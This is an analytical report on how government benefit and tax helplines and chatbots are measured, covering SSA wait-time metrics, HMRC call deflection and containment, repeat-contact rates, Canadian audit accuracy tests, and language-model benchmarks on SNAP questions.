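Neither number describes the service perfectly. Waiting an hour for a callback is much less unpleasant than spending an hour on hold, since the caller can cook dinner or go to work in the meantime, and SSA is right to offer callbacks. But someone whose payment has stopped still can't get help during that hour. SSA also doesn't estimate when it will call back, so the caller has to stay near the phone.

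The average speed of answer can also improve without anyone waiting less. If ten callers each wait 40 minutes to speak to someone, and five stay on hold while five accept a callback, the average is 20 minutes because the callbacks count as zero. If nine accept a callback, the average falls to four minutes.

By a less flattering measure in SSA's performance report, only 13.9% of calls in fiscal 2025 met the agency's service level of under 10 minutes. SSA doesn't say which calls the percentage is based on, but it evidently doesn't count accepted callbacks as instant answers here, or the figure would be far higher. The target for fiscal 2027 is 75%, which would be a considerable improvement for callers if SSA keeps the same definition.

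Waits fell in 2025 because of extra staff as well as automation. The number of employees available for the line had dropped from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June. In July SSA began assigning around 1,000 local office workers a day to answer national calls, and the average speed of answer went from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. The auditors credited both the new phone system and the extra staff, but did not examine whether the reassignments hurt the local offices.

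### What SSA took off its website

SSA changed the telephone figures on its public website repeatedly during fiscal 2025. The auditors list these examples:

| Month | What SSA published |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Average speed of answer |
| November 2024 | The same, plus the percentage of callers who reached staff |
| March 2025 | 13 more measures for the year to date, including average hold time and average wait for a callback |
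| April 2025 | Only three of those 13, but also six new charts, three new totals or averages for the year, and four live figures on current waits and queues |
| June 2025 | Nine charts, four live figures, and four measures for the year to date, including the answer rate and busy rate |
| July 2025 | Only average speed of answer, calls handled by automation, total callers served, and the percentage of calls answered within given times |
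| August 2025 | Average speed of answer and calls handled by staff, plus five charts comparing the results with earlier years |

SSA stopped publishing hold times and callback waits in July, which left average speed of answer as the main public measure of waiting. It continued to track both and gave the figures to the auditors. SSA staff said the changes reflected what successive leaders, five in that year, thought mattered most to the public.

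Bisignano told lawmakers that SSA had changed the measures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov. That is a plausible reason to remove a live display, since someone who sees a two-hour wait may not call, but a weaker one for removing monthly averages, which few people would look up before dialling. The cuts also went beyond phone measures. In a June 2025 article posted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), USA Today counted 34 real-time measures that SSA had stopped publishing, including how long it took to approve some applications.

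Warren also asked for some figures that SSA did not have. SSA had no median wait, which would have shown a typical caller's experience better than the average, because a few very long waits can raise an average. It also did not record its estimated wait when a caller accepted a callback, so the auditors could not test whether callbacks came within that time.

### Test calls and the invitation to hang up

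In autumn 2025 AARP called the 800 number about 25 times to test the bot. On some calls the bot couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with low incomes who are disabled, blind or at least 65.

AARP asked the bot about estimating a benefit. The bot only pointed to the website, then told callers who had finished to "feel free to hang up". AARP repeated the question and got a slightly more relevant reply that ended with the same invitation. If AARP had hung up after the first reply, the call would probably have counted as handled by automation.

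The invitation makes sense for callers who have what they need, and the bot also asks whether there is anything else. But the invitation encourages callers to do what SSA later counts as success. Asking whether the answer helped would give SSA a clearer record.

Kristen Dama, the legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, gave AARP other examples. One client called to ask whether SSA had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, and the bot replied with information about a federal railroad retirement programme and domestic partnerships. The bot disconnected other clients once it had classified their questions as answered. Under SSA's definition, these calls could also count as handled. Dama added that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

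These accounts prove very little about how often the bot fails. AARP chose the questions itself and acknowledged that its results were not scientific. Even if 25 calls were chosen at random and five failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 39%. Legal-aid lawyers rarely hear from people whose calls went well.

Warren's staff ran a larger test in June 2025, making just over 50 calls. The calls that reached a person took an average of 102 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The average hold time that month was 64.5 minutes in SSA's complete records. The staff's small sample gave a figure that was too high by more than half, but it was still closer to what callers on hold experienced than the official average speed of answer, 13.3 minutes.

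The accounts do show that the bot can give a useless answer without SSA counting it as a failure. To find out how often this happens, SSA would need to check a random sample of its automated calls.

### SSA's case and the results for fiscal 2026

*Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), an SSA press release, presents the audit as a vindication and emphasises its finding that the agency's published metrics were accurate. The auditors were mainly checking whether SSA had applied its own formulas correctly to its own data, and an average that counts callbacks as zero-minute waits can pass that check. The press release says the "average wait time" fell to 7 minutes in September, but callers who stayed on the line that month were waiting 19 minutes.

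Social Security's telephone service did improve. Hold times, callback waits and abandoned calls all fell sharply between January and September 2025, and none of those trends depends on the zero-wait rule. The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* reports that some independent observers also saw at least slight improvement by mid-2026. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research organisation, worried that Bisignano was choosing his figures selectively but said she hoped she was wrong.

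SSA reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, and no busy messages in the last six months, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). An SSA statement in the Cibola Citizen, a local newspaper, gives an average of 0.6 minutes for July. Busy messages stopped partly because the phone system can now hold more calls. The old system could hold about 12,000 before callers heard a busy message, while SSA can set its own limits on the new one and has allowed up to 40,000 in some queues.

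The best evidence of progress is the number of callers who reached a person, since the change in counting automated calls doesn't affect it. The table for Senator Collins shows that staff on the national line served 22.9 million callers between October 2025 and April 2026, up from 17.5 million in the same months a year earlier. Local office staff answered 11.8 million calls, down from 15.3 million. The combined total rose by about 1.8 million, or 6%. Some of the national line's gain may have come from moving local office staff to it, although local offices also received far fewer calls.

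SSA said it was handling 40% of calls through routing and voice recognition. That figure is probably a share of callers served. In the first seven months of fiscal 2026, self-service accounted for 37% of callers served but only 27% of calls received. The 40% could also include calls that the software only routed to the right employee. Self-service was on course for about 23 million calls over the full year, well short of the 37 million SSA had projected. SSA may have based that projection on the inflated total for fiscal 2025.

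Average speed of answer was also the main dispute when Bisignano appeared before a House committee in June 2026. PLANSPONSOR's *Bisignano, Lawmakers Get Testy in Clash Over Social Security* reports that Republicans praised his results, while Democrats argued that the measure understates what callers go through. Representative Judy Chu asked him whether callbacks counted as a zero-minute wait. He confirmed that they did but disputed the nearly two-hour wait she cited from the audit, saying that callbacks generally came in under 30 minutes, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. Both figures could be right, because the audit covered the previous fiscal year and callbacks were already much faster by the end of that year.

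The advocacy group NCPSSM says that SSA considers a call complete when a bot answers or the caller requests a callback. The audit supports only part of this claim. SSA does stop counting wait time toward its average speed of answer when a caller requests a callback, but it doesn't count the caller as served until staff have called back. And the bot has to give at least one response or complete a task before SSA counts the call as handled.

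No comparable audit covers the fiscal 2026 figures yet. *Social Security Administration Publishes Six New Audit Reports* (2026) lists the inspector general's reports released by 1 October, on subjects such as child benefit overpayments and IT spending, and none is about the phone line. SSA could settle the argument about callbacks without an audit by publishing how long they take, which it already tracks. The results it announced in October did not include that number.

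## Do people come back after an automated system has ended their call?

When an automated system ends a call without solving the problem, many callers will try again. An agency that links the second call to the first can correct its containment rate without surveying callers. Public bodies in Britain have tried to count this kind of contact since the late 2000s, with mixed results.

### Failure demand

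In *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)*, management consultant John Seddon (2009) defines failure demand as demand caused by "a failure to do something or do something right for the customer". He came across it in the mid-1980s at a company that sold computer equipment by phone. The head of the business wanted more sales, and another consultant had suggested staff bonuses. Seddon instead spent three days listening to calls. About half came from customers with a complaint or a problem, such as a wrong item or a bill they couldn't understand.

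Seddon gives two examples from housing benefit, which helps people pay their rent. In one, a council changes someone's housing benefit but doesn't update their council tax at the same time. The claimant calls to ask why they got a demand for tax that the benefits staff had said would change. In the other, an office loses documents between the front desk and the processing team, then asks the claimant to bring them in again.

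An AI agent could handle both calls well by explaining that a corrected tax bill is on its way or confirming which documents are missing, and the agency could fairly record each question as answered. But neither call should have been necessary. Seddon warns that managers often class such calls as useful work because staff could deal with them. An agency with a high resolution rate may therefore be resolving many problems that it created itself.

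Seddon puts avoidable contact at up to 80 or 90% in councils and police forces. The article doesn't include the data behind that range, and he runs a firm that advises organisations on this problem, so it is safer to treat the range as a claim about the worst cases.

Failure demand also includes some first-time calls, such as one prompted by a letter that makes no sense. Not every repeat contact is failure demand, since someone may call about a payment date and then, in the same week, about a new baby, without anything having gone wrong.

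### England's indicator of avoidable contact

The British government turned the idea into National Indicator 14 (NI 14), one of the measures that English councils had to report. It covered contact "of low or no value to the customer", according to the data page for the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *NI 014*. The page's summary describes a different calculation, which compares all contacts with all resolved requests. Suppose a council gets 1,000 contacts, resolves 600 requests and judges 300 of the contacts avoidable. The figure would be 30% based on the page's title, but 60% or 167% based on the summary, depending on which number is divided by the other.

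Seddon thought the official guidance was wrong to define avoidable contact through examples, which he expected to start arguments about what to include. He also objected to using the rate of avoidable contact as a target. One county council had reported a rate of just 15%, but he found that its managers were counting failures as useful contact. Managers elsewhere had told staff to ask people not to call back.

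Asking people not to call can be reasonable. Telling them "You don't need to call, we'll write by Friday" saves everyone time if the letter arrives. If the letter doesn't come, the council has lowered its count of avoidable contact by making it harder for people to report a problem.

Ministers dropped NI 14 in 2010, the year they scrapped the whole set of national indicators after councils complained about the burden of reporting. Officers at Copeland Council, in north-west England, recommended that the council keep collecting the figure. They said the percentage itself had never been the purpose, and wanted to use it to find services that needed fixing.

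### A third of calls to the tax authority

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to millions of families. *Customer service* (2024), a study by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, shows how calls to HMRC ended. The figures are in millions, and the auditors scaled up the last column from 11 months of data.

| How the call ended | 2019–20 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
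|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser answered | 26.3 | 20.5 | 16.3 |
| HMRC deflected the caller | 11.0 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| The caller gave up in the queue | 3.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| The caller heard a busy message | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| All calls | 45.4 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

HMRC deflected about a quarter of calls in 2022–23 and about a third the following year. Some callers heard a "soft" message, which described the online options but let them stay on the line. Others heard a "hard" message, which told them they could not speak to an adviser. HMRC at first used the messages only as advice, but later began ending some calls when it believed the caller could finish the task online.

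HMRC did not know how many of these people succeeded, because it couldn't follow them from the phone to the website. Of callers who heard a deflection message, 28% were satisfied, compared with 63% of those who spoke to an adviser. Satisfaction is a weak guide to resolution, since someone can be annoyed at being sent to a website and still finish the job there. But these figures give no reason to assume that most of the 12 million deflected calls ended well.

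In summer 2023 HMRC closed its helpline for people who file their own tax returns, known as Self Assessment, for three months. It considered the trial a success because the closure had not reduced the number of returns or payments. But organisations that advise vulnerable taxpayers reported large increases in calls to their own helplines. Some people had evidently sought help again from these organisations, which HMRC's phone records could not show.

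### What the 72% includes

HMRC classed 72% of its calls in 2023–24 as failure demand, up from 65% in 2018–19. Its definition includes people who call to check progress before HMRC's own deadline has passed, and people whose own errors led to a penalty, so HMRC's mistakes didn't cause all of these calls. At least 13% of all calls were from people checking progress, but HMRC had no numbers for the other categories. The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC measure the failures it causes separately from those its customers cause, and set a target for reducing the total.

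The share could also have risen from 65% without service getting worse. If 65 of 100 calls are failure demand and 10 of the other callers switch to an app, failure demand becomes 65 of 90 calls, or 72%, although nothing else has changed. HMRC expects the share to keep rising as simple tasks move online.

HMRC also estimated that 66% of calls were avoidable because the caller could have used its online services. Since 66% and 72% add up to 138%, at least 38% of calls must belong to both groups. A typical example might be a call about a delayed refund that the caller could have tracked online. Tracking it online could avoid the call, but the refund would still be late. The 66% figure also doesn't account for whether callers are able to use online services, and HMRC thinks that around a fifth of its customers could need help to do so.

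In a 2022 survey of HMRC customers, 69% of individuals who had used both the phone and online services in the previous year said they had phoned because they couldn't resolve their issue online. This suggests that a large share of the callers HMRC was deflecting to online services had already tried them. The 69% is not a failure rate for HMRC's website, because it leaves out people who never phoned, whether they finished everything online or got stuck.

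The auditors then put 53 queries about taxes and Child Benefit to HMRC's digital assistant, a chatbot that directs people to guidance. It fully resolved 51% of them, and most of the rest would probably have needed an adviser. Searching the online guidance by hand resolved 79% of the same queries. In 20 of the unresolved cases, the auditors found no guidance on where to get further help. They chose the queries to illustrate common problems, so the results don't give a failure rate for real users.

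HMRC reported that 66% of the assistant's users did not ask to be passed to a webchat adviser. This is a containment rate, so it would include a user who got no useful answer and wasn't told how to reach an adviser.

Two of HMRC's newer services suggest that an agency can prevent repeat calls by telling people how their applications are progressing. Its online Child Benefit service cut the time from application to payment from about 20 days to three for the simplest claims, and it texts people about their progress. A new system for registering businesses for value added tax (VAT) also sped up processing, but applicants could not track their registrations. Despite the faster processing, HMRC still received many calls and letters from people asking what was happening, according to the National Audit Office. The auditors do not say how many people called about Child Benefit, for comparison.

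### HMRC's "digital containment" measure

In 2023–24 HMRC improved its measures of what people do after they use its online services. One of them, "digital containment", is the share of users who do not call a main helpline within seven days. In 2023 it was 97% for the HMRC app and 94% for the online Personal Tax Account. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives a combined figure for each year:

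| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who did not call within seven days | 93.8% | 95.0% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Users who did call | 6.2% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

This measure improves on ordinary containment because HMRC checks what the person did next. The share who called also fell by more than half in three years. But the 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because few people call HMRC in any given week. HMRC has about 45 million individual and business customers and received roughly 36.5 million calls in 2023–24, or about 1.5 calls a week for every 100 customers. Even if each call came from a different person, more than 98% of customers would not call in an average week, whether or not they had used the app.

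People often open the app just to look up a tax code or their National Insurance number, and have no reason to call afterwards. Their visits raise the average containment rate and can hide poor results for harder tasks. In 2023–24, fewer than a third of customers who started an online claim for tax relief on work expenses completed it. Someone who abandons that form and never phones counts as digitally contained. HMRC could learn more by calculating the rate separately for people who left a task unfinished.

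The measure also misses many ways of getting back in touch. The National Audit Office notes that the measure covered five main helplines, while HMRC had 312 phone lines, and that HMRC did not know whether users wrote in afterwards. HMRC received 22 million letters and forms in 2022–23. Its similar measure for web guidance also misses some contact. More than 96% of readers did not open a "contact us" page within five days, but readers who already had the phone number could have called without opening that page.

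### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A rise in digital containment could mean that people have given up on the phone line. That was a serious possibility in 2023–24, when HMRC was closing helplines and answering only about two-thirds of attempts to reach an adviser. It is less likely to explain the latest figures, because a slightly smaller share of online users called in 2025–26 even though calling had become easier. HMRC answered 85.1% of attempts to reach an adviser that year, meeting its target for the first time since 2017–18, and the average wait fell from almost 19 minutes to under 13.

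Other evidence is less encouraging. HMRC says that around two-thirds of the calls its advisers handled in 2025–26 could have been resolved online, about the same as its estimate two years earlier. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, reports in *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026) that HMRC missed five of its six headline targets. Taxpayers and their agents still rated its service below the expected standard.

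A later report from the National Audit Office again put failure demand at almost three-quarters of calls, according to Tax Adviser's *HMRC need to break vicious cycle of ‘failure demand’* (2025). In a 2024 survey with ICAEW of tax agents' dealings with HMRC, the Chartered Institute of Taxation estimated that a system for tracking progress could save 1.7 million hours of call handlers' time a year. That seems optimistic, because HMRC's advisers spent about 4.1 million hours on calls in 2023–24, and tracking would have to cut that by about 40%. HMRC's figure of 13% for the share of calls about progress is a minimum, but the true share would have to be about three times as high to save that much time, unless these calls take much longer than average.

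In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, drew a harsher conclusion from the phone figures, saying HMRC had been "too willing to let its telephone services fail" in order to push people online. HMRC's head at the time, Jim Harra, called this "completely baseless" (Markson, 2025, *PAC chair defends criticism of HMRC’s customer service approach*). HMRC later rejected several of the committee's recommendations (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC rejects recommendations to improve customer service performance*). Data on repeat contact could show whether the people HMRC sent online got what they needed there, though not what HMRC intended.

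HMRC is building systems that should make such a check easier. It has combined its records into a registry of 97 million entries covering 54 taxes, benefits and duties, and connected the registry to its call-handling system. A new contact-centre platform and a shared record of each customer's contacts are due to go live in phases from 2026–27. HMRC could in principle use these to see that someone used the app on Monday, wrote on Wednesday and called the following week.

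### How to calculate a repeat-contact rate

An agency can start with every call that ended in its automated system and look for further contact from the same person. Two formulas are useful:

- Repeat-contact rate = contained calls followed by another contact from the same person about the same matter within the window ÷ all contained calls
- Containment without return = contained calls with no such contact ÷ all calls that entered the system

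The easiest way to identify repeat callers is to match phone numbers, but this makes errors in both directions. If a husband calls about his pension on Monday and his wife calls from the same phone about her disability benefit on Wednesday, the system may count a repeat call. If a man calls from home and then from a friend's phone, the system will miss the repeat. Matching on a verified identity is more accurate, but it leaves out people who hung up before the security questions. They are probably among the most likely to call again, so a rate that covers only verified callers will tend to be too low.

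Even perfect matching of calls to callers can't identify someone who has given up. Suppose a woman calls three times about a missing payment, reaches only the automated system each time, and then gives up. Her first two calls are each followed by another, but her third isn't, so it looks like a success. The same is true of the last call in any series of failures.

Most systems label each call with a reason, and the simplest rule is to count a repeat when two calls from the same person have the same label. But a failed change of address may lead to a missed letter, a missed interview and finally a call labelled "payment stopped", which this rule would count as a new matter. Counting every further call would catch it but would also include calls that are about new matters. An agency could publish both rates and have staff read a sample of the calls counted only under the broader rule.

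Silver, the Parloa executive, looks for a repeat call within 24 hours, and HMRC looks for one within seven days. Both windows are short for benefit inquiries. If someone changes their bank details on the 2nd of the month and the update fails, they may not find out until payday on the 28th. A longer window catches more of these failures but also more unrelated calls, so the best length depends on the inquiry. A few days may be enough for a question about a payment date, while a change to the record needs a window that runs past the next payment. The agency must also wait for the window to close before it publishes. With a 14-day window, a March figure published on 1 April will miss many of the people who called late in the month and then called again.

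The agency should look for return contacts by letter, web chat, online message and office visit as well as by phone. It will still miss some. When Dolores Taylor, the Alaskan pensioner, finally got help through a senator's office, SSA's phone records would have shown only that she had stopped calling.

### The 1,000 calls, two weeks later

In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 calls to a benefits line ended in the automated system. Suppose each of the 600 came from a different person, and 180 of those people contact the agency again within 14 days about what seems to be the same matter. The repeat-contact rate is 180 out of 600, or 30%. If the agency counts only the 420 people who did not return, containment falls from 60% to 42%.

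The invented breakdown below shows how the returns might be spread.

| How the first call ended | Callers | Returned | Did not return | Repeat-contact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed and confirmed a transaction | 150 | 10 | 140 | 7% |
| Heard an answer and hung up | 250 | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Went to a website | 120 | 50 | 70 | 42% |
| Hung up without an answer | 80 | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Total | 600 | 180 | 420 | 30% |

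The breakdown is more useful than the total because the agency can use it to find where the problems are. Here it would start with the website, since two in five of the people it sent there came back. The 42% also still includes 30 people who never got an answer, and without them the figure is 39%.

Repeat contact can also lower the estimate of savings. If staff take all 180 repeat calls, automation has spared them 420 calls, not 600.

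### Returns that aren't failures, and silence that is

Some of the 180 may have called about something new. Perhaps staff review the calls and find 45 people like this, such as a man who checked his payment date one week and reported a new job the next. If the first calls settled those 45 people's original questions, the number of successes rises from 420 to 465, or 46.5% of all calls.

Other people call back as part of the normal process. A caller might hear which documents a claim needs, find them and call back to ask where to send them. The agency could perhaps have given both answers in the first call, but it would be harsh to count that call as a failure.

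Outcomes for people who don't call back are harder to check because there is no second call to review. The agency would have to contact a sample of the 420 people who didn't return and look at their case records. If a quarter of the 420 still had the same problem, the number of successes would drop by 105, from 465 to 360, or 36%. The two corrections move the rate in opposite directions, so the share of matters resolved could be higher or lower than 42%.

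Repeat contact about the same matter is fairly good evidence that the first call failed, but not hearing from someone again is only weak evidence that it worked, especially when it is hard to get through. If an agency lets its queues grow, some people will stop trying, and its repeat-contact rate may fall for that reason alone. Those people may also lose money they are owed. An agency should therefore publish the rate alongside its waiting times and the share of calls it answers.

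The rate also needs to be compared with the rate for calls handled by staff, because people call back after those too. In HMRC's surveys for 2023–24, only 71% of customers who spoke to an adviser said they had achieved what they needed that day. A 30% return rate for the automated system would look respectable if 28% of callers return after an adviser deals with their question, but poor if only 10% do.

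Comparing all callers handled by the automated system with all those handled by advisers would be unfair to the advisers, who get the harder cases. A fairer test is to pick one type of inquiry, send a small random share of those callers straight to an adviser, and compare how many from each group come back. The agency would still need to check on the people in both groups who don't come back.

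## How often are the answers correct?

Repeat-contact rates miss wrong answers that callers believe, so finding those mistakes requires checking the answers against the rules. Auditors did this for the Canada Revenue Agency in 2025, and several groups have since tested language models, the technology behind most new chatbots, on hundreds of benefit questions.

### Test calls to the Canada Revenue Agency

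Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls to the agency's staff, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). They asked up to five questions per call about benefits, individual tax or business tax. All the questions were general, so staff could answer without opening anyone's account.

| Subject | Accurate | Likely range | Complete | Likely range |
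|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 56% | 42–69% | 33% | 22–47% |
| Individual tax | 17% | 9–30% | 17% | 9–30% |
| Business tax | 54% | 40–67% | 31% | 20–45% |

The likely ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance variation in a small sample. The auditors did not publish how many calls they made on each subject, so the ranges are estimates based on an assumed 48 calls each. Groups of 48 would produce all six percentages after rounding and would account for nearly all of the 150 calls to the main enquiry lines. The other 17 calls went to a line for the northern territories.

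The percentages could also refer to questions, not calls. The ranges would then be narrower, but not by much if an agent who gets one question wrong tends to get the next one wrong too.

Even at the top of the range for benefits, staff gave wrong answers about three times in ten. The gap between benefits and individual tax is too large to be luck, but the gap between benefits and business tax is not. The auditors did not publish their questions or marking rules, so outsiders can't judge how hard the test was.

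### Real calls, and the agency's 94%

The auditors also marked recordings of 153 real calls, 51 on each subject. With these recordings, they could include account-specific questions, such as the status of a child benefit claim.

| Subject | General: accurate | General: complete | Account-specific: accurate | Account-specific: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 89% | 89% | 98% | 90% |
| Individual tax | 50% | 38% | 93% | 86% |
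| Business tax | 80% | 80% | 71% | 61% |

Staff answered benefits questions much more accurately in these recordings than in the test calls. The published percentages fit 8 accurate answers in 9 general benefits calls and 41 in 42 account-specific ones, which add up to the 51 in the sample. With only nine general calls, though, the true accuracy rate for that type could be anywhere from 57% to 98%. Real callers may also ask easier questions than auditors do.

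The high scores on account-specific benefits questions are more reliable. They also make sense, because an agent can read the status of a claim off a screen but has to find and interpret a rule to say who qualifies.

The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings but stressed to MPs that most of its calls are account-specific. It put its accuracy at 94%, based on its own review of more than 100,000 calls, and said the Auditor General had confirmed this figure for account-specific calls. The recordings support that claim for benefits and individual tax, but not for business tax. The agency also called 167 calls a small sample. It described them all as enquiries from individuals, but they covered all three subjects, so the sample behind the 17% was even smaller. The small sample is a fair reason to doubt the exact figure, but even 30% would be very poor.

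The agency's own reviews were lenient. When the auditors re-marked 51 of them, they agreed that 80% of the benefits calls were accurate, but they found only 60% complete, while the agency had rated them all complete. One reviewer had passed a call after checking a single answer, though the other answers were wrong. The auditors also found that the agency had not corrected what it had told a caller after a reviewer spotted the mistake.

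### What staff were scored on

Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an agent's performance score, or slightly less according to the audit's summary. Average call length and keeping to the schedule each made up 22.5%. An agent could in theory get every answer wrong and still score 91%. Spending two extra minutes checking a rule could lose an agent points for slow calls. The agency agreed to give accuracy more weight and planned to finish reviewing its scoring by September 2026.

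The agency had also lowered its standard for answering the phone. At the time of an earlier audit in 2017, the standard was to answer 80% of calls within 2 minutes, and in 2019–20 it became 65% within 15 minutes. The agency had met the old standard by blocking many calls before they could join the queue. It has met the easier one only once, in 2022–23. In 2024–25 it answered 18% of calls within 15 minutes, and the average wait was 31 minutes.

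Many callers therefore never got an answer from a staff member. On the benefits lines, staff answered 27% of the calls received in 2024–25, down from 48% a year earlier. Automated services handled 53%, up from 33%. The audit did not test the accuracy of the automated phone service.

### Six questions for Charlie

The auditors asked Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, six questions, two on each subject, and it got two right. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes Charlie as a rule-based system that chose its answers from prepared scripts. Other publicly available AI tools, which the auditors did not name, got five of the six right.

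A six-question test can rule out very high accuracy but little else. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would get two or fewer answers right in about one of 800 such tests, and one that is right 70% of the time would do so in about one of 14. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Unpublished, 2025) reports that the agency at one point measured Charlie's accuracy at 70%, and the auditors' result doesn't disprove that figure. The other tools got three more questions right, which suggests they are more accurate but could be luck. Only two questions were about benefits, too few to give a useful score for that subject.

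The six questions also can't show whether Charlie did better or worse than the staff, because the audit doesn't state whether the auditors asked the same questions by phone.

In November 2025 the agency replaced the scripts with generative AI. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the agency put the new version's accuracy at about 90% in tests before release, but said it could not confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every conversation. But it could measure a 90% accuracy rate to within three percentage points by reviewing a random sample of about 385 answers.

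The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the chatbot helped people find answers to more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026. If 10% of those answers were wrong, the chatbot gave about 66,000 wrong answers. The agency had told MPs that chatbot sessions eliminate phone calls, but people may also decide not to call because they believe a wrong answer.

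AI Answers, a separate Canadian government service, covers several departments, including the revenue agency and the department for employment and social benefits, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Canada.ca (2025) reports accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three successive live trials. People asked 7,851 questions, and experts evaluated 30% of them. The results are promising, but they combine benefits with subjects such as immigration and health.

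Anatoliy Gruzd, a researcher quoted by CFJC Today, argued that the agency should fix the answers its staff give before relying on AI, because chatbots depend on accurate data from staff. This is less of a problem for a chatbot that draws on official web pages instead of what staff say on the phone. But if staff get a rule wrong because the guidance is confusing or incomplete, a chatbot that uses the same guidance may well get it wrong too.

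### True answers that leave out the deciding fact

The auditors marked 56% of the test answers about benefits accurate but only 33% complete. If all the complete answers were also accurate, about two in five of the accurate ones left out something that mattered.

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), for example, helps people on low incomes buy food, under federal rules that leave many choices to the states. Suppose a Californian with $10,000 in the bank asks whether they can get SNAP and is told that it has limits on savings. This is true of the programme, but the vast majority of applicants in California face no asset limits, while all applicants in Texas do, according to Dave Guarino, who tests language models on SNAP questions (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino’s SNAP evals*). The reply omits the state rule that decides the caller's case,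 so they may never apply.

The missing fact often depends on something the caller hasn't mentioned. In this case, a good agent would ask which state the caller lives in before answering. An auditor who marks each sentence as true or false would give the first reply full marks, so a test of benefit answers should list what each answer must include.

### How well do language models answer SNAP questions?

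In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put the $10,000 question to about 45 models and found that newer ones did much better. That is good evidence of progress on a rule that confuses many people, but a single question can't show how a model would do on the rest of SNAP.

The evaluation company Vals AI built a much broader test, *Public Benefits Bench*, with SNAP policy experts. It has 459 questions covering every state, and Vals AI uses 230 of them for its published scores. The experts listed what a reliable answer to each question must contain, usually about seven items. One model answers the question, a second plays the claimant and replies to any follow-up questions, and a third marks the conversation against the experts' list.

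These were some of the scores on 12 October 2026, when the models could both search the web and ask follow-up questions. The last column is the model's average working time per question.

| Model | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% | 30 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% | 48 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.8% | 26 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | 61 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3% | 3 minutes |
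| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 51.8% | 1 minute |

A phone agent can't keep a caller waiting half an hour for an answer. The best score from any model that took under two minutes was 51.8%, so the highest scores in the table are a poor guide to what a phone agent could do today.

The score is the share of required items that the model's answers contained, not the share of answers that were right. Vals AI confused the two in its summary of an earlier version, where it reported that the best model gave correct answers 71.7% of the time. The difference can be large. Suppose each answer needs seven items and a model supplies 77% of them. If its omissions are scattered at random, about 16% of its answers will be complete, but if it supplies either all seven items or none for each question, 77% will be complete.

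An incomplete answer can also be safe. In one published example, a claimant in Missouri asks how long unspent benefits stay on their card after they stop qualifying. According to the experts, Missouri removes the money 274 days after it was paid in, even if the claimant is still using the card. The model explained the two methods that federal rules allow, stated that it couldn't confirm which one Missouri used, and advised the claimant to plan for the stricter one. The answer met three of the five requirements, but a claimant who followed its advice would still have spent the money in time.

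The marking is also imperfect, as the marking model, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with human experts on only 80.6% of a sample of 124 requirements. In about two-thirds of the disagreements, the model failed something the expert had passed, so the scores may be a little low. The model could also favour the two top models because they come from the same company, although three candidate markers from other companies agreed with the experts about as often.

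In Vals AI's main study, asking follow-up questions helped the models more than searching the web did. Models that could do neither averaged 28.2%. Web search alone raised this to 32.7%, follow-up questions alone to 52.7%, and both together to 58.4%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in the June version of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* follow-up questions added only about seven points, roughly the same as web search. Still, it would be unwise to deploy a benefits agent that never asks about a person's circumstances before answering.

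Scores also varied by subject, averaging 56% on reporting a change and 57% on denied or terminated benefits, though there were only 14 questions on the second subject. Vals AI concludes that no general-purpose model is reliable enough for SNAP guidance, partly because many local procedures appear only in agencies' internal manuals. An agency's own chatbot could do better if it had access to those manuals. The benchmark doesn't include scores for human staff on the same questions, so it can't show whether a caller would be better off with a person.

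### GOV.UK Chat's 90%

The accuracy of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, rose from 76% in an early test to 90% by its launch in May 2026, according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. The Government Digital Service (GDS) had people review 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from its web pilot. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the six criteria used to mark answers. One is groundedness, which means that the answer sticks to the GOV.UK text the system has retrieved.

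Grounding answers in retrieved pages helps prevent invented rules. But a grounded answer can still be wrong for the person asking if the system retrieves a page about the wrong benefit or misses the page with the relevant exception.

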